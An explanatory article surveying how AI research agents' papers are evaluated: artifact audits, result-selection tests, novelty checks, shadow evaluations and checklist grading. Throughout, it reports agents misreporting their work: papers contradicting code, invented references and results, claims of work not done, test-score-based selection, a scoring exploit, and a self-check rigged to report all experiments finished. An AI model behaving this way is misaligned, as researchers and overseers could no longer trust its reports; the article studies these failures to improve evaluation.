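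The researchers also tested whether faster hardware would help. Codex repeated the eight topics that need graphics processors on Nvidia H100s instead of the slower A6000. The paper gives the number of H100s as one in one place and eight in another. The average score with artifacts fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26, and the researchers conclude that computing power is not what limits the agents. This is plausible for Codex, which planned small experiments. The researchers did not repeat the test with Claude Code or Kimi Code, whose more ambitious plans might have benefited more.

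The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading venue, but this was their own verdict rather than a conference's, and they knew that agents had written the papers. They didn't audit human papers in the same way, so the study can't show how much more often agents' papers contradict their artifacts than human papers do. But the differences among the three agents are much too large to be due to chance, and a mismatch in 77% of papers would be alarming whatever the human rate is.

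### Why papers and artifacts disagree

Meng and colleagues at Google Cloud traced mismatches to their causes. They ran their own agent, ScientistOne, and four others on five problems in computer systems, such as moving data cheaply between cloud providers. All five agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each wrote three papers per problem, for a total of 75.

| | Score reproduced | Broke the task's rules | References not found | Method matched the code |
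|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

An agent can pass one check and fail another. DeepScientist's scores nearly always reproduced, but two-thirds of its papers described a method that differed from the code, and a fifth of its references matched no real publication. The AI Scientist-v2 retrieved its references from a database before writing, so none were invented, but fewer than half of its scores reproduced.

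Seven papers by The AI Scientist-v2 failed the score check, and in four of them the writing model had taken the score from a different experiment. One of the four reported 25.39, a result from an ablation, for a program that scored 22.79. Another reported a score worse than the program's real one, so at least some of these errors look more like carelessness than an attempt to impress.

AutoResearchClaw generates code and writes papers in separate phases, and the model that writes the papers is never shown how the code works. That model therefore made up names and descriptions for methods from the experiment records, which explains why only three of the 15 papers matched their code.

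A failed check doesn't always mean the paper is wrong. Some of AutoResearchClaw's scores failed to reproduce because the rerun lacked files the program needed, or because the auditors used a slightly different scoring program. All three of its missing references were the same entry, a real paper listed under an informal title. An auditor should look into the cause of a mismatch before calling it fabrication.

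ScientistOne did best on every check, but its developers designed both the agent and the audit. Before it finishes a paper, ScientistOne checks the draft for many of the faults that the audit looks for. This is a sensible way to build an agent, but an independent audit would be more convincing. The developers also had to adapt the other agents to these tasks. They say that a poor fit between The AI Scientist-v2's usual workflow and the tasks caused much of its rule-breaking and lowered its score for matching the code.

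The audit also made mistakes. AI judges voted on whether a program had broken the task's rules. Only two of five noticed that one DeepScientist program exploited the scoring system, so the program passed, even though the judges had caught the same exploit in an AI-Researcher program.

### Faults in how an agent chooses its results

Even a paper that matches its final code and results can mislead if the agent tried many things and reported only the luckiest result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (first released in September 2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source agents, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, for four faults of this kind: choosing easy datasets, training on test data, choosing flattering measures, and selecting results by their test scores.

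The researchers invented a task so that no model would have already learned the answers. The agent had to develop a program that classifies sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as whether a sequence contains exactly three triangles. For each fault, the researchers set up an experiment to expose it.

In the test of dataset choice, the agent had to choose four datasets from a list of 20 versions of the task. The versions ranged from easy to very hard and appeared under random names and in random order. When the list gave the best previous score on each dataset, which hinted at its difficulty, 47% of The AI Scientist-v2's choices came from the easiest group. Without those scores, 18% did. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

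To detect training on test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that has not trained on the test data cannot predict which labels were flipped, so its accuracy should not go much above 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either agent had trained on the test data. However, The AI Scientist-v2 reported an accuracy of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs because it had used only part of the data or generated its own, which the papers did not always mention.

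For the third fault, they defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to those with many colours. They then added errors to the test data that mainly lowered one of the measures. Neither agent consistently picked the measure with the higher score. The order of the instructions did influence Agent Laboratory, which reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where that measure came first.

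Both agents had the fourth fault, using test scores to choose between methods. Researchers normally choose using training and validation data, and use the test data once, for a final measurement. Luo and colleagues took five attempts from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the attempt with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. An agent that ignored test scores would choose as before. The AI Scientist-v2 went from never choosing the worst attempt to choosing it in 49% of trials, and Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%.

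To test whether an auditor could find these faults, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of which had it. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, no better than guessing. It was right 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for detecting training on test data, from 46% to 80%.

Even with full access, the auditor found only 78% of the faults and raised false alarms on 30% of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a particular fault, 100 projects would produce about eight correct alarms and 27 false ones, so a person would have to check each alarm before accusing anyone. Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by editing code and logs, and naturally occurring ones may be easier or harder to spot. The study still gives a good reason to require logs, because the audit revealed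 almost nothing about these faults without them.

### Checking whether the statements are true

All these comparisons can miss an error that appears in both the paper and the code. If an agent chooses the wrong statistical test and reports the result accurately, the paper will match its artifacts. To catch such an error, someone has to repeat the analysis independently.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates statements from reports written by an agent of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. The agent receives a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either an analysis or a published paper. The team extracted 102 statements from three reports and gave them to expert scientists without the supporting code or citations. The experts ran their own analyses or searched the literature, then marked each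 statement as supported or refuted.

Experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall, including 85.5% of those based on data analysis, 82.1% of those based on the literature, and 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted findings. These percentages imply that experts supported 11 of only 19 statements in the last group, so the true rate for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

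This matters because readers usually care most about the interpretation. Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so at these rates about five would be wrong, possibly including the main conclusion. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. They also chose the three reports themselves, as representative examples, so a typical report's accuracy may differ.

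### Looking for copied ideas

The artifacts can't show whether an idea is new. Only 38% of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with a description of any method for checking novelty, and such checks can be poor. In Beel and colleagues' test, the first AI Scientist searched Semantic Scholar and labelled all 12 ideas as new, including micro-batching, a well-known way to process training data in small portions.

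Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals, four published examples from an earlier study of AI-generated ideas, and ten papers by the first AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matched one or two existing papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method combined parts of two or three earlier works.

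The experts gave 18 documents, or 36%, a score of 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24%. The confirmed cases included three of the ten AI Scientist papers and two of the four published examples. The earlier study had also used expert raters, but to judge novelty rather than to look for a source. One of its examples followed an existing method for estimating a model's uncertainty but renamed the terms, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

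The experts were told to assume plagiarism, which may have led some of them to see too much similarity. In four cases, the source paper's authors lowered the score by at least two points. The experts also did not examine any documents written by people, where they would probably have found some borrowed ideas too. A close match does not prove that the model copied anything, since it could have reached the same idea independently. This makes little difference when judging an agent's originality, because the idea was already known either way.

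Software was much worse at finding the sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 existing papers as new proposals. Given a proposal and its source, GPT-4o recognised the copying 89% of the time, but only 69% of the time when it had to search for the source itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 89% to 51%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 proposals they were given. The main difficulty at the time was finding the right paper to compare, though newer models may search better.

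People can find overlaps with existing work that agents miss. In ResearchArena, human inspectors noticed that the method in a Claude Code paper on data cleaning was very similar to an existing one called ShapleyPipe, which the paper neither cited nor compared with its own. Checking that the paper's references were real and its numbers correct would not have revealed that the main comparison was missing.

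### Honest papers that don't matter

A paper can pass every one of these checks and still be trivial. An agent could correctly show that a small model trains equally well with 100 or 110 steps of warmup, release all its code, and cite the right papers. The result might even be new, if nobody had thought the question important enough to study.

Only two of Codex's 39 papers in ResearchArena contradicted their artifacts, but 16 had experiments too limited to show much. In one, Codex tested an idea that was close to earlier methods, using a single model and a single set of small images. According to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, both kinds of AI review gave papers credit for being honest about negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength.

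ScientistOne's papers passed nearly all of Meng and colleagues' checks, yet a separate AI reviewer recommended accepting only six of the 15. Its most common criticisms were that papers lacked comparisons with published methods and did not measure a complete system's performance. These are faults in the choice of experiments, so checking the result files could not have found them. Kosmos's developers acknowledge that their accuracy figures do not measure whether its analyses were the ones most likely to produce interesting findings. They know of no reliable automatic way to judge this and rely on scientists who know the field.

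## Grading by researchers who know the question

An audit can show that a paper is honest, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether the paper answers its question. Researchers who have just spent months on the same question are often best placed to do this. In a shadow evaluation, they give their question to an agent before publishing their own answer, then grade the paper it writes.

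### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues introduced the method as part of CRUX, a project that Kapoor and colleagues set up to carry out open-world evaluations. It has five steps:

1. The evaluators find a good paper that its authors have not yet made public.
2. The authors write down the main research question and some background, without hinting at a promising approach.
3. The authors help the evaluators set a budget that is large enough for a serious attempt.
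4. The agent works on the question and writes a paper, without access to the authors' paper or findings.
5. The authors review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission, and the evaluators read the logs to find out what went right and wrong.

Unlike most blind reviewers, the original authors know the closest earlier work and have often tried the obvious approaches themselves. The evaluators also run the agent and report on every attempt, so readers know how many attempts the successes came from.

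The agent must also make the choices that fixed-metric tests leave out, such as which hypotheses to pursue and when to abandon one. It can't have learned the answer in training or find it online, because nobody has published it.

A shadow evaluation also resembles how many forecasters expect AI to speed up research, with people handing whole projects to agents and judging the results. But people still choose the question. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, Kapoor said the study did not assess research taste, the ability to decide what is worth studying.

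### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues ran shadow evaluations on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which they call Personas, is about stable patterns in how a language model behaves. The agent had to find out whether these patterns break down into separate traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It also had to test whether changing a trait affected some behaviour that the agent had not trained for.

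The second paper, which they call TabPFN, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models read labelled examples alongside the new rows and need no further training. If the new rows differ from the examples, accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but ignores harmless changes in the data. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new rows and use some property specific to this kind of model.

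For each question, the team ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The agent had $3,000 in credit for the language model, further credit for graphics processors, a Linux computer and access to the web. It could check its remaining time and money at any point and give work to subagents, separate copies of the model with their own instructions. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished PDF. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewers, including the Stanford reviewer that scored the ResearchArena papers.

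The team intervened three times. It repaired a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the agents' sessions. It added 24 hours to the original five days, because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer recommended rejecting and had listed what they would do with more time. It asked the agents to rewrite their papers in plainer language, because the drafts were very hard to understand.

### Two rejections

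David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reviewed the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. Both recommended rejection.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
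| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa objected that the agent had no principled reason for picking its five traits, such as cheerful and verbose, and that its results did not extend to a set of ten. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of each trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which could make its control over the model look better than it was. The paper itself reported that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method that steers the model while it runs. Even after the rewrite, Africa found the prose so hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done.

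In the TabPFN project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen knew from experience that these signals do not work, so the agent's results were probably right, but its conclusion was much too broad.

The agent instead proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. Nguyen recognised it as an existing method or part of one. The alarm beat two established detectors on artificial changes to the data, scoring 0.76 (guessing gives 0.5), but it scored only 0.60 on real changes. A careful blind reviewer could have noticed the leap in the argument, but would have been less likely to recognise the method.

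Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. Africa also found one result interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers changed how the model wrote without making it behave badly in general.

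The agents did well at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves, including repeated crashes on four rented machines. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a stronger conclusion. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The papers would probably have done well in an audit of numbers and code, but both reviewers rejected them.

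### How the projects went wrong

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the CRUX team, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, a lack of creative problem-solving, a failure to backtrack, poor awareness of time and money, and a tendency to drift from instructions.

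The agents showed poor judgement in their early experiments. Each started with its most ambitious idea and tested it on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. These tests were too weak to rule out an idea, but the agents treated disappointing results as decisive and moved on to something less ambitious. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours.

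At that point the agents needed to redesign an experiment or look at the question differently, but they mostly made smaller claims instead. Africa observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The agents could also have started again by creating subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The TabPFN agent had more than 100 hours left when it rejected its last approach, and it spent them on a paper arguing that the task was impossible.

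Neither agent spent half its language model credit. R&D World reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had again recommended rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

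The agents also forgot or ignored instructions as the days passed. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid review, worth $60, from the best outside tool, but only one agent used it. During a long run, the scaffold has to compress the record of earlier work to make room for more, and Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of their instructions when this happened.

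### Good advice, badly used

The agents' own reviewer recommended rejection in every round and raised many of the experts' main criticisms. It called the Personas traits "hand-picked", as Africa did, and pointed out that the failure of six statistics did not prove that nothing would work. But it listed these problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but no more useful.

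The agents also paid too much attention to praise. The Stanford reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, while the other outside tools were much more critical. Both agents mentioned the favourable verdict in their final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that current models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews to train better research agents. But the evidence is weak because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right. The agents' reviewer was also too lenient, giving mostly weak rejections to papers that the experts rejected outright. A better test would include some good papers on the same questions, such as the original papers.

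### What the researchers expected

Before seeing any results, 12 of the study's coauthors predicted how the agents would do. They knew how the scaffold worked but didn't know the research questions.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A 30% chance of at least a weak accept (median) | Both papers rejected |
| The agent will take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid (10 of 12) | Small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data |
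| The agent will get stuck on errors it cannot fix (9 of 11) | The agents fixed all but one |
| The agent will report results selectively (7 of 11) | The team found no significant case |
| The paper will have obvious formatting faults (7 of 11) | Both papers broke the page limit |

Most of the researchers were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty, but right to expect shortcuts. Although they study AI agents for a living, their estimates of the chance of a weak accept ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

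They also gave a median 60% chance that an agent would answer its question in a new and defensible way, or at least impress the reviewer, without producing an acceptable paper. Whether the agents managed this is debatable, because the reviewers liked some of the work but neither agent substantively answered its question.

### A second model on the same question

To see whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused the problem, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. The limits on time and money were the same. Whenever the agent stopped early, a loop restarted it and gave it a new AI review of its draft.

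This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours it could not use. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, began testing one at a larger scale only when the money was running out, and had a few hundred dollars left for writing. Its paper had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution. However, the agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between settings, which the first TabPFN agent had hardly used, and it honestly reported a negative result.

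This run makes it less likely that the failures were specific to one model or scaffold. But the published expert reviews cover only the first two papers, and the team judged the third itself. The third paper also addresses the same question as one of the first two, so it provides no evidence on whether an agent would do better on a different kind of problem.

### Could the graders have been biased?

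Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Both also coauthored the CRUX study, and Stephan Rabanser, who coauthored the TabPFN paper, was on the core team that ran the study.

Any of this could have lowered the scores. Africa complained, in a side comment that would not have appeared in a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent that answers the question well but in an unexpected way could lose marks for this. Reviewers could also be too generous if they expect little from an AI system and give it credit for things they would take for granted in a colleague. Nguyen, for instance, praised the TabPFN paper's honesty.

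Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor. They released the reviews and other materials so that outside experts could judge, but held back one paper and its detailed logs because the original study was not yet public. The main criticisms don't depend on the reviewers' taste. Anyone can see that a few failed signals don't prove that every signal will fail, and AI reviewers with no solution of their own raised the same objection. Bias might have lowered a score from 3 to 2, but it is unlikely to have caused a good paper to be rejected.

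The graders' knowledge that an agent wrote the paper would matter more if the paper were borderline. One solution would be to give another group of researchers the same question and the same six days, then have the original authors grade both papers without knowing which came from the agent. This would also show how much people can achieve in that time. The original authors took much longer than six days and used far more computing power, so the study can't show whether the agents did worse than people would have under the same conditions.

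### Two questions, one scaffold and a required paper

Two failures are too few to estimate the agents' success rate well. The team chose questions typical of empirical work at leading conferences, so agents may do better on more routine research. The logs are more informative than the two scores because the agents made similar mistakes on very different questions, but the logs aren't enough to determine how common those mistakes are.

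Cong Lu, who helped create The AI Scientist and now works at the startup Recursive Superintelligence, told *Nature* that the agents lacked guardrails. Lu thought a tighter scaffold, similar to The AI Scientist's, would easily fix some of the problems. According to Huxiu, Kapoor responded that the team had tried to give the agents a fair chance and was improving the scaffold, testing better models and collecting more papers.

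Lu is probably right about some of the failures. A simple program could reject any draft over nine pages or prevent the agent from finishing early. The CRUX scaffold barred the agents from starting to write in the first 48 hours, but a subagent could waive this rule if it judged that they had explored enough. A stricter scaffold could remove that exception.

It is less clear that stricter rules would improve the research. The loop around GPT-5.6 Sol kept the agent working until its money ran out, but the agent's experiments were still too small. The team had also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the scaffold after some early trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single results, and the changes did not seem to help.

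Faults in OpenClaw may also have done some harm. The bug that crashed sessions forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues think this made little difference, because the two runs failed in similar ways. The TabPFN run, which had more resets, did receive the lower score, but two runs are far too few to show a connection.

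The design also required each agent to write a paper, whereas a researcher with no good results might reasonably have reported that the project had failed. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this requirement may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present a series of failures as a discovery. The requirement doesn't explain why the agent stopped looking for alternatives so early. A future study could let the agent submit a short report instead, and have the experts judge whether it was right to stop.

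### The team's own views

Some members of the core team are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to start improving themselves rapidly in the near future. The results fit that view, and the team had many opportunities to influence them when it chose the questions, designed the scaffold and interpreted the logs.

The team disclosed this and recruited coauthors with different views. Some of these coauthors disagree that the agents lacked creativity. They think the agents got stuck on an early belief and could not use criticism. Better handling of feedback might solve that problem, but not a lack of creativity. In AI as Normal Technology, the team says it would like people who disagree with it to join the core team in future.

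Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the study with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. A second negative result would be much more persuasive if they fixed the questions and scoring in advance and people who expect rapid progress helped choose them.

### Conditions in place of an answer key

One way to limit graders' bias is to have them say what a good answer must do before they see one. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on a larger scale, with ten scientists and 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nearly all the scientists were current or former staff of US national laboratories. For each paper, one of its authors proposed a follow-up study that, to their knowledge, nobody had published.

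Nobody knows the result of such a study, so there is no answer key. But a scientist can still list conditions that any convincing answer must meet. In the warmup example, a researcher who doesn't know whether small models need a long warmup could require several random seeds for every setting, a separately tuned learning rate for each warmup length, and at least two model sizes. A paper could meet these conditions whether or not long warmup helped.

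Lee and colleagues asked the scientists for the research direction and their criteria, then had Claude Opus 5 turn these into a detailed task and two checklists. The scientists reviewed the drafts line by line and made 112 edits. One task is to find a better way to choose which measurement to take next when mapping an unknown function. The draft required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. After revision, the highest standard required the new method to match existing methods on at least four of the five, using at most half as many measurements.

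About half of the tasks have no single number to improve. In one, for example, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results become useless, and it has to work out which experiments would show this.

A paper has to pass three checks:

- **Integrity.** The work is honest. For example, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same papers, the reported values must trace back to recorded outputs and the method must match the code.
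- **Completeness.** The agent has supplied everything the task asks for, such as the paper, code and logs.
- **Sufficiency.** The work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

The agent sees all of these conditions before it starts, so it doesn't have to guess what the scientist wants. For each check, the judge calculates the fraction of checklist items the paper satisfies. In the strict version, the paper must satisfy all of them. Lee and colleagues also report a lenient version that requires 90%.

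These conditions are necessary for a good paper but may not be sufficient, because a dull or badly argued study could meet them all. They may also partly reflect what Claude thought to include in the draft, since a busy scientist can correct a list more easily than notice what is missing from it.

### Nine agents, 135 papers

Lee and colleagues tested nine agents, each in a scaffold suited to its model. Every agent received the 15 original papers with their code and data, and wrote one follow-up to each. There was no time limit. If an agent stopped before finishing, the researchers restarted it, for up to five rounds. Each follow-up took about 14 hours on average.

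None of the 135 papers passed all three checks, and 114 failed the integrity check.

| Agent | Integrity items satisfied | Other checklist items satisfied | Papers that passed the integrity check | Papers that met at least 90% of the conditions for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
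| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The zero is partly a result of the strict rule. If a checklist had 30 items and an agent had an independent 84% chance of satisfying each one, it would satisfy all 30 only about once in 190 attempts. Many papers also failed for reasons unrelated to their findings, including 128 in which required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. Many good papers by people would probably fail for this reason too. Nobody had yet carried out the follow-up studies, so there are no human papers to compare.

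The integrity failures are more serious. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. The strict rule does not explain most of these failures, because 104 papers would still fail at a 90% threshold. Scientific failures were also common, with 83 papers missing targets that the scientists had set.

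The agents' results differed widely. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 papers, while six agents never passed it. GPT-6 Astra also wrote the only paper that was both honest and complete. Each company's most recent model in the test did much better than its earlier ones, so conclusions about agents from mid-2026 may have been out of date by the autumn.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the two CRUX papers, in which Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results. In *Into the Unknown*, the text and code disagreed in all 15 of the model's papers, and nine of them claimed work it had not done. The CRUX agents were told to double-check what their subagents reported, which may have helped. The standards also differed, since the CRUX team looked for attempts to make the conclusions more attractive, while a single unintended mismatch is enough to fail the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*.

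Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found some of the failures that the CRUX team had described. In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced the required work with something easier. The most common problem, in 58 runs, was that the agent checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off the list that its program ran. It then built its completion check from the same list, so the check reported that all 41 experiments were finished.

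Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent and found no meaningful link between how long the agent had worked and how many items its paper satisfied. The agent may have spent longer on harder tasks, so extra time could still help on a given task.

### Can an AI judge apply a scientist's conditions?

The scientists set the conditions, but an AI system, GPT-6 Astra, did the grading. It judged every paper four times and passed an item only if at least three judgements agreed. Astra was also the highest-scoring agent, so it may have favoured its own work. It rated Claude Opus 5.5 slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on both checklists, so it did not simply favour its own company. A judge from another company should still grade the same papers to see whether the ranking changes.

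To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read papers by three of the agents, without telling them which agent had written each paper. They then compared each of the scientists' criticisms with the judge's verdict on the matching checklist items.

| What the scientists commented on | Criticisms | Covered by the checklists | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
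| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect result in the first row is weaker than it looks because it covers only criticisms. A judge that failed every paper on every item would also have agreed with all 41 of them. The test also left out GPT-6 Astra's papers, so it can't show whether the judge scores its own papers too high.

The checklists were least useful for judging scientific quality, where the judge captured only about 48% of the scientists' criticisms. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had led to the new study. The judge had given the same paper good marks because it discussed many earlier methods. Lee and colleagues conclude that the checklists can test whether a paper meets a scientist's minimum conditions, but experts still have to judge whether the work is good.

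*Into the Unknown* is a useful complement to shadow evaluations. It covers many more questions and agents, and its criteria can't change after the graders have seen a paper. But a shadow evaluation is more likely to recognise a good answer that nobody anticipated, if the graders are open to it.

### Published papers and outside experts

Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar study in the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues, *Real science is harder than benchmarks* (2026). It tested specialised research agents on questions from published studies, including one on agent-based modelling, which simulates many interacting individuals. The agents wrote complete papers, and experts who had not written the original papers compared the two.

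Using outside experts removes one source of bias, because they have no solution of their own to defend. They are also easier to recruit, since evaluators can use any published paper without having to find authors willing to share unpublished work. But outside experts may know less about the exact question, and comparing the agent's paper with the original may still lead them to mark down a different approach.

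Using published papers also makes success harder to interpret. An agent may have seen the original paper in training or may find it online, and could then write a good paper without doing the research. Failure is easier to interpret, because access to the answer should only have helped. Evaluators could reduce this problem by using papers that appeared after the model's training ended and blocking access to them during the run.

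Anton Sinitskiy, the last author of that study, also worked on one that began with practical problems instead of finished papers. In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) first gave autonomous systems three such problems, including predicting which patients with certain inflammatory diseases will not respond to treatment. Researchers can compare these predictions with what happened to the patients, so they don't have to rely only on an expert's opinion of the paper.

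## Judging by results that can be checked without a reviewer

Expert opinion matters less when a project has a fixed target. The target may be a published method's score, a finding other researchers have already made, or a theorem to prove. A program can then do much of the judging, or a judge can follow a checklist. But whoever sets the target has already done part of the research, so each kind of target leaves some stages untested.

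### Beating a published method

An evaluator could turn the warmup project into a test of this kind by giving the agent a published paper on warmup, with its code and data, and asking for a lower error rate. The agent would have to find a better method and show that it works, but it wouldn't have to decide whether warmup is worth studying or what would count as progress.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Cloud AI Research that attempted 107 such problems. The problems came from 38 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, five accepted at ICLR 2026, and 64 chosen as spotlights at ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. The selection process included checking that the papers' results were reproducible.

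ScientistTwo first lists the weaknesses of the published method and proposes ideas for fixing them. It tries each idea on a small part of the benchmark, then on all of it if the early results are good. An AI critic decides whether to accept, adjust or drop the idea. The system tests up to eight ideas, some based on the results of earlier ones, and picks the best.

The system then runs ablations to see which parts of the method matter, and writes a paper. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises the draft, and the system runs new experiments and revises the paper in response, up to twice. If no idea beats the published method, the project ends without a paper.

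ScientistTwo improved on the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 10, with the original papers first and ScientistTwo's papers second in each pair.

| Source of the problems | Problems improved | Average gain | ScholarPeer scores | Stanford reviewer scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 33 of 38 | 13.9% | 6.2 and 7.3 | 5.5 and 5.6 |
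| ICLR 2026 | 4 of 5 | 3.8% | 6.8 and 7.0 | 5.2 and 5.4 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 49 of 64 | about 35% | 6.9 and 7.6 | 6.1 and 5.7 |
| All | 86 of 107 | 25.2% | 6.6 and 7.5 | 5.8 and 5.7 |

(The ICML gain and the overall scores for the original papers follow from the other figures.)

The average gain was 25.2%, but a few big improvements pull it up, and the median was only 7.7%. The average also leaves out the 21 failures, and counting each as zero would lower it to about 20%. Percentage gains also depend on the measure. Cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is a 50% improvement, but the same change expressed as accuracy, from 98% to 99%, is an improvement of about 1%. Part of the winning margin may also be luck, because the system picked its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark.

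One of the team's showcase papers presents a method for forecasting time series, such as electricity use. Across seven datasets, its average squared error was 2.5% lower than the published method's, and its average absolute error was 0.2% lower.

Nam and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers rate ScientistTwo's papers higher than human papers. ScholarPeer did, but ScientistTwo revises its papers to improve their ScholarPeer ratings. The Stanford reviewer, which was not used in the revisions, rated ScientistTwo's papers slightly above the NeurIPS and ICLR originals but clearly below the ICML originals. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet consistently reach spotlight level.

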